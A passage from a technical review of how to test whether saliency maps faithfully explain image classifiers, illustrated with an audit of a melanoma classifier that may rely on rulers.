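where the sum runs over all the other classes. Anything that all the logit maps share drops out of the differences. For the plain gradient and classifier A, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.25 × (−2, 3) ≈ (−0.37, 0.56), with or without the added g.

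With two classes, the drawback is again the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero for confident predictions. It is a single number for each photograph, so it doesn't change how a plain gradient map looks after rescaling. But it distorts comparisons between photographs, and small irregularities left over from training can outweigh a very weak gradient. In integrated gradients, the factor also varies along the path.

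Published advice conflicts on whether to use logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, particularly for integrated gradients, but suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse on its benchmark, where Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities and integration-based methods did better with logits. Results for gradient methods fluctuated.

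The 2023 paper also proposes the log probability. With two classes, its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, so it also vanishes for confident predictions. The logit difference also cancels the common term, so it remains the best choice for the clinic's two-class classifier.

A classifier's predictions do not completely determine its saliency map. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a small ripple, ε × sin(mx), to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. Two classifiers with nearly the same predictions can therefore have very different gradients, whichever score the auditor chooses.

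### Small changes to the photograph

A single classifier can also have very different gradients at two photographs that look the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that their network classified correctly. They found that changes too small to notice could move the highlighted area to a different part of the picture without changing the label or greatly affecting the network's confidence. This happened with maps from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, although integrated gradients was the hardest to disturb.

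Those changes were deliberate, but random noise is more relevant to a clinic. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The differences were mostly local, and the overall shape of the maps did not change much. An auditor who adds up the values over a whole ruler should therefore get steadier results than one who looks at individual pixels.

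Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely visible change to an image could make its map resemble almost any other map while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They showed this for six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP. Guided backpropagation had withstood the slight alteration in Nie and colleagues' panda experiment, but that alteration targeted the label, and a map that survives it may not survive a change that targets the map itself.

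Both papers attribute the effect to curvature. Suppose the score is the brighter of two pixels, f = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute with a single ReLU as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51) the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1). The two images are almost identical, yet all the importance has moved from one pixel to the other.

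The images that share a score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient changes direction abruptly at each edge. A deep network has many edges, so a photograph is often close to one. Because images have so many pixels, tiny changes to thousands of them can also add up to a large effect on the gradient.

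Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

change in the map ≤ β × C × d

Here the map is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the two images measured along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. Lowering β makes softplus smoother, which limits how fast the map can change. When β is large, softplus is almost as sharp as a ReLU and the bound is too loose to be useful.

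### Is the map wrong, or is the model irregular?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency methods are broken. The gradient is supposed to measure how the score responds to tiny changes to a given image, and it does so correctly for both images. The maps differ because the network responds differently at each one. In the example of the brighter pixel, the gradient (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.50) is correct because only x₁ affects the score there when the changes are small enough.

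This defence is sound, but it doesn't help the clinic much. The auditor wants to know what the model would predict without the ruler. Removing the ruler is a large change to the photograph, and the gradient only describes the effect of changes so small that camera noise can exceed them. If two indistinguishable photographs have different maps, at most one map can be a good guide to the effect of removing the ruler, unless that effect also differs between the photographs.

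The same defence works less well for a logit that contains a term shared by all the logits. The gradient correctly describes that logit, but the auditor needs to explain the label, which depends on the differences between logits.

### Smoothing the map, and what it costs

One remedy is to average the gradient over a larger neighbourhood of the input, as SmoothGrad does. In the example of the brighter pixel, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the two maps to about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). They are now nearly the same and show that both pixels matter in this neighbourhood.

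Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the ReLUs with softplus functions, with β around 1, when computing the map, without changing the classifier. This needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Both methods made maps considerably harder to manipulate, though not impossible.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured a different kind of stability, between networks trained on different data. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the networks' maps for the same test images. The smoothed maps used noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the range of pixel values. In the table, overlap is the number of pixels in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 500 of at least one.

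| | SSIM | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for the plain gradient, but 0.122 still means that only about 110 of the 500 pixels were the same. The price is fidelity, by which Ye and Farnia mean closeness to the unsmoothed map. Their bound on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grows in proportion to the noise, and in their experiments the distance grew steadily too. (A map can be far from the raw gradient and still be faithful to the model, as the brighter pixel shows.)

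Whether this stability is desirable depends on the map's purpose. Ye and Farnia recommend more smoothing for researchers who use a classifier to learn about a disease, because the findings should not depend on which photographs were in the training set. For finding errors in a particular model, they prioritize fidelity. The ruler question is an example of this. If one network learned to use rulers and the other did not, their maps should differ, and heavy smoothing could hide the difference.

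### Training the model to have steadier maps

Another remedy is to make the model itself less irregular. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) links clearer saliency maps to adversarial robustness, which means that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image rarely change the predicted label. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on images altered in this way.

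Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it helps in some ways and does harm in others. They also tried adding a block near the start of the network that blurs each channel, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the originals. These are their results for the plain gradient on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
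|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Concentration of the map (Gini index) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability relative to the output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness score (ROAD) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made maps more stable when the images contained random noise, and blurring improved this further. But the measure in the third row, which relates changes in the map to changes in the logits, got worse with adversarial training. Blurring reversed most of that decline, but the plain gradient was still slightly less stable by this measure than after ordinary training on all three datasets that Bhusal and colleagues used. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper gives two different values for the blurred network, 4.36 and 4.16, which fall on either side of the 4.25 for ordinary training.

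In one study, 65 graduate students rated the maps from blurred networks highest. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave these maps 3.33 for containing enough information to understand the decision, compared with 2.99 for adversarial training alone and 2.08 for ordinary training. These ratings measure only how convincing a map is.

The loss of accuracy is the main obstacle. Few clinics would accept a drop from 96% to 67% for tidier maps. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 90.9% to 80.8%. A milder method, which penalises large gradients during training, lowered the accuracy of Srinivas and Fleuret's ResNet-18 from 78.01% to 76.60%. But each of these methods produces a new model. Its maps may be steadier, but they are not evidence of whether the classifier the clinic already uses relies on rulers.

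### Why a perfectly stable map can be worthless

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index for the stability of explanations:

reliability = 1/(1 + drift)

The drift is the average distance between an explanation and its versions after small, harmless changes, such as a little noise in the input or a minor update of the model. A program that ignores the image and the classifier and always outputs the same map has a drift of 0, and therefore a perfect reliability of 1. The same problem appears in Sengupta and colleagues' own comparison, where two general measures of statistical dependence, which do not explain individual predictions, scored higher than gradient-based methods. They present the index as an addition to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

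The weight test would detect the constant map, but not every map that is too stable. Two photographs can get the same score for different reasons. Classifier A gives a melanoma logit of 3.1 both to the photograph with the lesion and ruler at (0.3, 0.9) and to one with a darker lesion and a greyer ruler at (0.15, 0.8). With plain skin as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes 1.2 points of logit to the ruler and 0.4 to the lesion in the first photograph, and 0.9 to the ruler and 0.7 to the lesion in the second. A method that gave both photographs the same map because their predictions were the same would be more stable than integrated gradients, but wrong about at least one of the photographs.

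## Testing whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the model uses

A map can change with the weights, stay steady under noise and still highlight the wrong pixels. The faulty program that swaps classifier A's two gradient values would pass both the randomisation tests and the stability tests. To catch it, an auditor has to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how the score changes, or try the method on a model whose cues are already known. Many medical studies instead compare the map with an outline drawn by an expert, which measures agreement with the expert rather than whether the model uses those pixels.

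### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that researchers still use in 2026. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks as most important, records the probability of the predicted class after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. If the map has found the pixels the model uses, the probability drops early and the area is small. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

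Suppose a saliency map ranks the five regions of a photograph in this order: ruler, lesion, hair, skin above the lesion, skin below it. The classifier's probability of melanoma changes as follows.

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Least important first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

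Each step removes a fifth of the regions, so the area under the first curve is

0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10/2) = 0.27

The area under the second curve is 0.73. This is also the map's insertion score if the program fills removed regions the same way in both tests, because restoring the most important regions first produces the same images as removing the least important first, in reverse order.

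A second map might rank the lesion above the ruler but otherwise match the first. If removing the lesion alone lowers the probability to 0.75, the second map's deletion score is 0.34. The two maps rank different cues as the classifier's main one, but their scores differ by only 0.07. The first step of the curve is more informative here, since removing the ruler lowers the probability by 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the lesion.

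On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Their method covers random parts of the photograph thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. It therefore builds its map using much the same operation as the tests. Gu and colleagues describe newer search-based methods, including their own, as directly optimising quantities aligned with faithfulness, which they measure by insertion and deletion. These methods should therefore do well on the two scores almost by construction.

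### What to put in the holes

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the program has to replace the removed pixels with something. Petsiuk and colleagues considered several options and found drawbacks in all of them. If the program reveals an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may label the picture "balloon". Blur avoids such sharp edges, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. They use a constant value in the deletion test, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. But on a skin photograph, a black patch might look like surgical ink or a very dark lesion, so covering the ruler with one could raise the probability of melanoma.

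The starting point also affects which kinds of map score well. Maps that spread importance widely do better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary information early, while sharper maps do better on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps test images close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from the original (with a black image, in that paper).

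When pixels are removed from an image, much of the drop in accuracy can come from the image looking unfamiliar to the network rather than from the lost information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the objects was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

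### Removing pixels and retraining

Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes the damaged photographs normal for the network that classifies them. A program computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measures accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and removal level. These are their results for ImageNet:

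| Accuracy after removing | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level, but guided backpropagation was slightly ahead of random at the 10% level. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than everything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

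Part of the problem was that the basic methods ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative gradient came last even though the score depends on it heavily. Ranking by squared values made all three methods slightly better than random. An auditor still needs the signs to tell whether a ruler raises or lowers the score.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found Grad-CAM among the best methods, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) got similar results on the same dataset. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

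Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose the clinic's classifier relies on rulers and ignores pen marks, though both are more common next to melanomas. If ROAR uses a faithful map to delete every ruler, the new network can learn to use pen marks and remain accurate. The map then scores poorly even though it correctly identified what the clinic's classifier uses. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing many removal levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last of the redundant cues is gone.

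The ROAR paper's demonstration on artificial data has the same problem. Only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the label, and the demonstration ranked the other 12 first, the worst possible order. Retraining exposed the bad ranking because accuracy stayed high until those 12 (75% of the inputs) were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and the paper treats this as a failure of the simpler test. But all 16 inputs shared a noise term, and a linear model can use inputs that contain only noise to cancel the noise in the others, so the original model probably did depend on some of the 12. The clinic needs to know how one particular model reacts when pixels are removed, which is what deletion measures. ROAR instead measures how much information about the label those pixels held.

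### What the shape of the holes gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) objected in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. Suppose a map highlights a ruler at the edge of most melanoma photographs but highlights the centre of most benign ones. After removal, a grey hole at the edge usually indicates melanoma. The new network can use the hole's position to make the diagnosis, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor ROAR score.

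Information theory separates the two sources. Let Y be the label, M the mask (the positions of the removed pixels) and X′ the damaged photograph, and let I be mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the network can see where the holes are, then

I(X′; Y) = I(M; Y) + I(X′; Y | M)

The first term on the right is the information about the label in the mask alone, and the second is the information the remaining pixels add. ROAR should measure only the second, but accuracy depends on the sum. Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise so that the mask is hard to see. ROAD then tests the original network without retraining, so it also needs much less computation.

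Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias in the other direction. They removed parts of bird photographs without using a saliency map, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and then retrained the model. With 90% of the area removed, accuracy was 61.95% for scattered pixels and 5.33% for the rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves some of every part of the bird visible, whereas a large rectangle can cover the whole bird. A map whose top pixels form a solid block therefore has an advantage, even if the block's location is arbitrary.

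Next they blurred existing maps before the test. A blur that uses only the map cannot add information about the model (the data processing inequality). Blurring still lowered accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Some of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive. The 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10 had pointed to the same cause, since smoothing another method's maps raised its score to about Grad-CAM's level.

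Maps that contain no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than maps that do. Suppose the label equals the first of two random bits, and half of the maps rank the first bit highest and the other half the second, depending on the model. After the top-ranked bit is removed, the best possible accuracy is 75% on average. If every map instead ranks the first bit highest regardless of the model, accuracy falls to 50%, and the ROAR score improves.

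Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the large advantage these two methods had in the 2018 results may therefore come from the shape of their masks. A random map is too weak a control for smooth maps. A better one is the map of a different photograph, which has a similar shape but doesn't match the content of the image being tested.

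### When the measures disagree

Two studies from 2026 applied these tests to real classifiers. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
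| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

Both maps score worse than random on deletion but better than random on insertion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows the disease all over, so removing one compact region leaves enough diseased tissue for the prediction to survive. This is plausible, but the shape of the holes probably also contributes. Deleting pixels in random order leaves scattered holes, and Hooker and colleagues showed that these can badly disrupt a network's predictions if it has not been retrained. That would make a random order look good on deletion.

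Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion is the more informative test for their photographs. But they chose between the tests after seeing the results, and the advantage on insertion is at most 0.03. Together, the two scores show that the highlighted region is enough to support the prediction, and that the network can make the same prediction without it. The second finding matters more when the region is a ruler, because an auditor mainly wants to know whether the diagnosis would change if the ruler were absent.

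In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) changed only the fill in this test. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tried three constant fills and attention masking, which leaves the chosen patches out of the transformer's calculations, so they need no fill. The table shows deletion scores, including those for gradient attention rollout, a version of attention rollout that also uses the class gradient.

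| Fill | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM appears hardly better than chance when tested with black fill, but far better than chance with attention masking. The black fill value was well outside the range of real scans, so even random patches of it quickly disrupted the prediction. Poolpol and colleagues favour attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly. That alone doesn't show that the test is right, and a stronger reason is that attention masking introduces no artificial colour. It works only for transformers, so a clinic with a convolutional network still has to choose a fill. The study used 116 test scans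 and a classifier with 57% accuracy, and its ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already found similar conflicts in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, where they applied several measures to the same maps of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) scored best, depending on the fill. When they removed the least relevant first, the ranking reversed and a plain edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour destroys little. Removing the least relevant pixels first is equivalent to insertion with the same fill, so the plant study found a version of the same conflict.

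Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had inflated it. A method that wins on average may thus give the worse map for the next photograph. All of this comes from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues recommend repeating the checks on one's own model and data rather than generalising from theirs.

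Adding more measures has not settled how to test explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They point out that the correct explanation is usually unknown, because finding it would require knowing how the model produces its output.

### Planting the answer

One way around this is to build a dataset in which the answer is known. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (BAM), Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, and labelled every picture with both its object and its scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good method should give the dog more importance in the first network's map than in the second's. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs,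 used for the randomisation tests, are based on a similar idea.

BAM tests only a comparison, because the correct value for the dog in the scene network's map isn't necessarily zero. That network might still react to the dog, for instance because the dog hides part of the bed.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) force a network to use the planted cue. They change the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them well, then add a visible cue that does. For the clinic, an extreme version would be to label lesion photographs by tossing a coin, then paste a ruler into every photograph labelled "melanoma" and no others. The lesion would then not help predict the label, so a network that ignored the ruler would get 50% of new photographs right on average.

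Accuracy then puts a lower limit on how often the network uses the ruler. Let r be the share of photographs for which adding or removing the ruler changes the label that the network gives. On those photographs it can be right at most every time, and on the rest it is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most r + (1 − r)/2, so

r ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

A network with 95% accuracy must depend on the ruler in at least 90% of photographs, so an auditor can check whether its saliency maps highlight the ruler. Zhou and colleagues tested saliency maps and two kinds of explanation for text models in this way, and found several problems. They recommend that new methods pass such a test before anyone relies on them.

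Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) studied the plain gradient in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each of their BlockMNIST images has a block with a handwritten digit, which determines the label, above or below a block with a pattern that is the same for every class. The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the same position, the maps no longer highlighted the patterned block.

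A linear model with one input per block reproduces the effect. Let the digit have the value 1 or −1, depending on the class, and let the other block be 0. The model

f = x_top + x_bottom

is always right. On the image (1, 0), the whole score comes from the top block, but the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient is correct as a rate of change, because a digit in the bottom block would have counted just as much. It is misleading as an account of which block produced this prediction. For the clinic's classifier, the gradient could likewise highlight an area of bare skin where rulers often appear in other photographs.

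Shah and colleagues also devised a version of ROAR, called DiffROAR, for real photographs, where nobody knows the correct answer. For a given share k of the pixels,

DiffROAR = accuracy after keeping the top k − accuracy after keeping the bottom k

Each accuracy comes from a newly trained network. A positive value means that the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful for predicting the label than those with the smallest. On four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, ordinarily trained networks often had values near zero or negative. Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive values, and on BlockMNIST their gradients were concentrated on the digit.

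This may be because an adversarially trained network has to keep its answer when the pixels change slightly, which it can do by ignoring weak signals. In the two-block model, if f counts a block only when its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, small changes to the empty block have no effect, and the gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0). The finding doesn't help much with the clinic's existing classifier, because adversarial training produces a different model. DiffROAR also retrains, so it shares ROAR's weaknesses, which makes its agreement with BlockMNIST important.

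A planted cue, such as a pasted ruler or digit, is easy to see and sits in one place, whereas a real shortcut may be a slight colour cast over the whole image. A method that finds the planted cue may therefore still miss the colour cast, though one that fails even this test is a poor choice for finding real shortcuts.

### Comparing the map with an expert's outline

Medical researchers more often compare maps with regions that experts have marked. They usually measure overlap, which is the area in both the highlighted and marked regions divided by the area in at least one of them. If each region covers 100 grid cells and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. A simpler measure, the pointing game, counts how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the marked region.

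In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. All eight located abnormalities less well than networks trained to locate them. In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines for ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven but did worse than a human benchmark, especially on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities.

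These results are a good reason not to use saliency maps to find a collapsed lung on an X-ray, but they don't show whether the maps are faithful. If the clinic's classifier is A, a faithful map highlights the ruler and barely overlaps a dermatologist's outline of the lesion. An edge detector that traces the lesion would score higher. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about cars: comparing a map with the car's outline penalises it for correctly showing that the classifier relies on the road.

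A low overlap can mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier relies on something else. A high overlap is also ambiguous, because an unfaithful map can highlight the lesion while the classifier uses the ruler. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a misleading high overlap is more dangerous, because it strengthens trust in a flawed model.

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a second network to produce saliency maps by finding the regions that a classifier needs. They trained one version with a single, fixed classifier and another with a changing pool of classifiers. The maps from the pool matched human-drawn boxes better, with errors on 33.4% of images compared with 35.7%. But Phang and colleagues caution that these maps may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, because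 they show what any classifier might use. Localisation scores also need a baseline, because even a box around the entire image, which requires no map, had an error of only 50.9%.

Outlines become useful once other tests have shown that a map is faithful. If that map falls outside the outlined lesion, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model is using a shortcut.

### What no reading of a map can guarantee

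The tests so far look for faults in particular maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a person who sees only the map and wants to infer how the model's output would respond to a change in one of the inputs. The theorem assumes that

- the method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do;
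- the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as the piecewise linear functions that ReLU networks compute;
- the question is about the model's behaviour near the photograph, and the baseline lies further away.

Under these conditions, no rule for drawing the inference from the map is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

Two models illustrate the reason. Each takes one input, the brightness of the ruler pixel, which is 0.9 in the photograph and 0.5 in the baseline of plain skin. The scores follow straight lines between the points in the table.

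| | Skin (0.5) | Greyer ruler (0.7) | Photograph (0.9) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Classifier D | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a single input, completeness fixes the map value at 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 for both C and D. But if the ruler were a little greyer, C's score would fall by 0.6 and D's would rise by 0.6. Suppose an auditor who sees the value 1.2 predicts a fall with probability q. The prediction is right for C with probability q and for D with probability 1 − q. Averaged over C and D, the auditor is right half the time for any q, no more often than someone who tossed a coin without looking at the map.

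A value of zero can also be misleading. A third classifier could give skin a score of 0, the greyer ruler 0.6 and the white ruler 0. Integrated gradients would then give the ruler a value of 0, although the score depends on the ruler's brightness.

When a linear method divides the total among many inputs, an input's share does not show how the score responds to small changes in that input. Suppose we add to any classifier a term that depends only on the ruler pixel, equals 0 near the photograph and equals c at the baseline. The classifier behaves exactly as before near the photograph. By linearity, the new map is the old map plus the map of the added term, which for integrated gradients is −c at the ruler and 0 elsewhere. We can therefore give the ruler any value by choosing c.

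The theorem describes the worst case. Trained classifiers may be more regular than D, and a map could then be a useful guide, but the auditor has to check that assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that violate completeness, such as the plain gradient, which gives the correct direction for a sufficiently small change but not always for a larger one. Completeness can answer the auditor's question if the question is about the comparison with the baseline. For example, replacing the ruler with skin lowers the scores of both C and D by exactly 1.2. With several inputs, completeness gives only the total change, because an input's share can differ from the effect of removing it, as in the earlier example of the product x₁x₂.

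The most direct solution is to state the question precisely and answer it by evaluating the model. Two evaluations, one with the ruler at 0.9 and one at 0.7, are enough to tell C from D. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the task is specified, evaluating the model many times can do better than complicated attribution methods. The clinic could take 100 photographs with rulers, edit the rulers out and record how much the melanoma logit minus the benign logit changes. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1, the average change is accurate to within about 0.2 logits (with 95% confidence). The edited photographs have to look like real ones, though, or the classifier may respond to the editing instead of the missing ruler.

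## Asking a saliency map about a concept the user has chosen

Kim and colleagues argue that saliency maps, even when faithful, are poorly suited to showing whether a classifier relies on the ruler. A clinic that already has maps may hope to use them for this because editing the ruler out of 100 photographs takes work.

### The argument step by step

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

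1. A saliency map describes one photograph.
2. Its values belong to pixels, whereas people think in concepts such as rulers, hairs and stripes.
3. The user can choose the photograph and the class, but not the concept that the map reports on.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to know whether rulers matter for melanoma in general has to look at many maps, decide what each bright region represents, and form an overall judgement by eye.

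The first premise is true by definition, but it causes problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that some maps can look fine even though the model relies on a shortcut, because not every photograph contains the shortcut. About 14% of the ISIC 2019 photographs contain ruler marks, so an auditor who looks at ten randomly chosen maps has a 22% chance (0.86¹⁰) of seeing no rulers.

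SpRAy, a method that the same paper describes, links each map to the maps most similar to it and divides the resulting network into clusters, so the auditor only has to look at a few maps from each cluster. If the classifier uses rulers, the maps that highlight them may form a cluster, but a person still has to recognise what those maps have in common. Maps that highlight rulers at the left edge and at the bottom edge may also end up in different clusters, because their bright pixels are in different places.

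Kim and colleagues describe an explanation as a function from the model's space, whose coordinates are pixel values or activations, to a space of human concepts. A saliency map stays in the model's space, so the viewer has to translate it into concepts.

Models that match images with text are an exception to the third premise, because a user can type in a phrase and get a map for it. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) compared seven methods on such requests, including "convex mirror" in a painting. The resulting map shows where the model finds the mirror, but not whether the model uses the mirror to decide something else. The clinic's classifier has only two outputs, melanoma and benign, so a user can't ask it for a map of "ruler".

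### Concepts that a location cannot identify

A map can mark the right region without showing which property of the region the classifier responds to. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as showing "where" but not "what". For example, a map might show that a classifier uses an animal's ears, but not whether it responds to a pointed tip or a narrow base. Similarly, the colour, texture and outline of a pen mark share the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels doesn't show which property the classifier uses.

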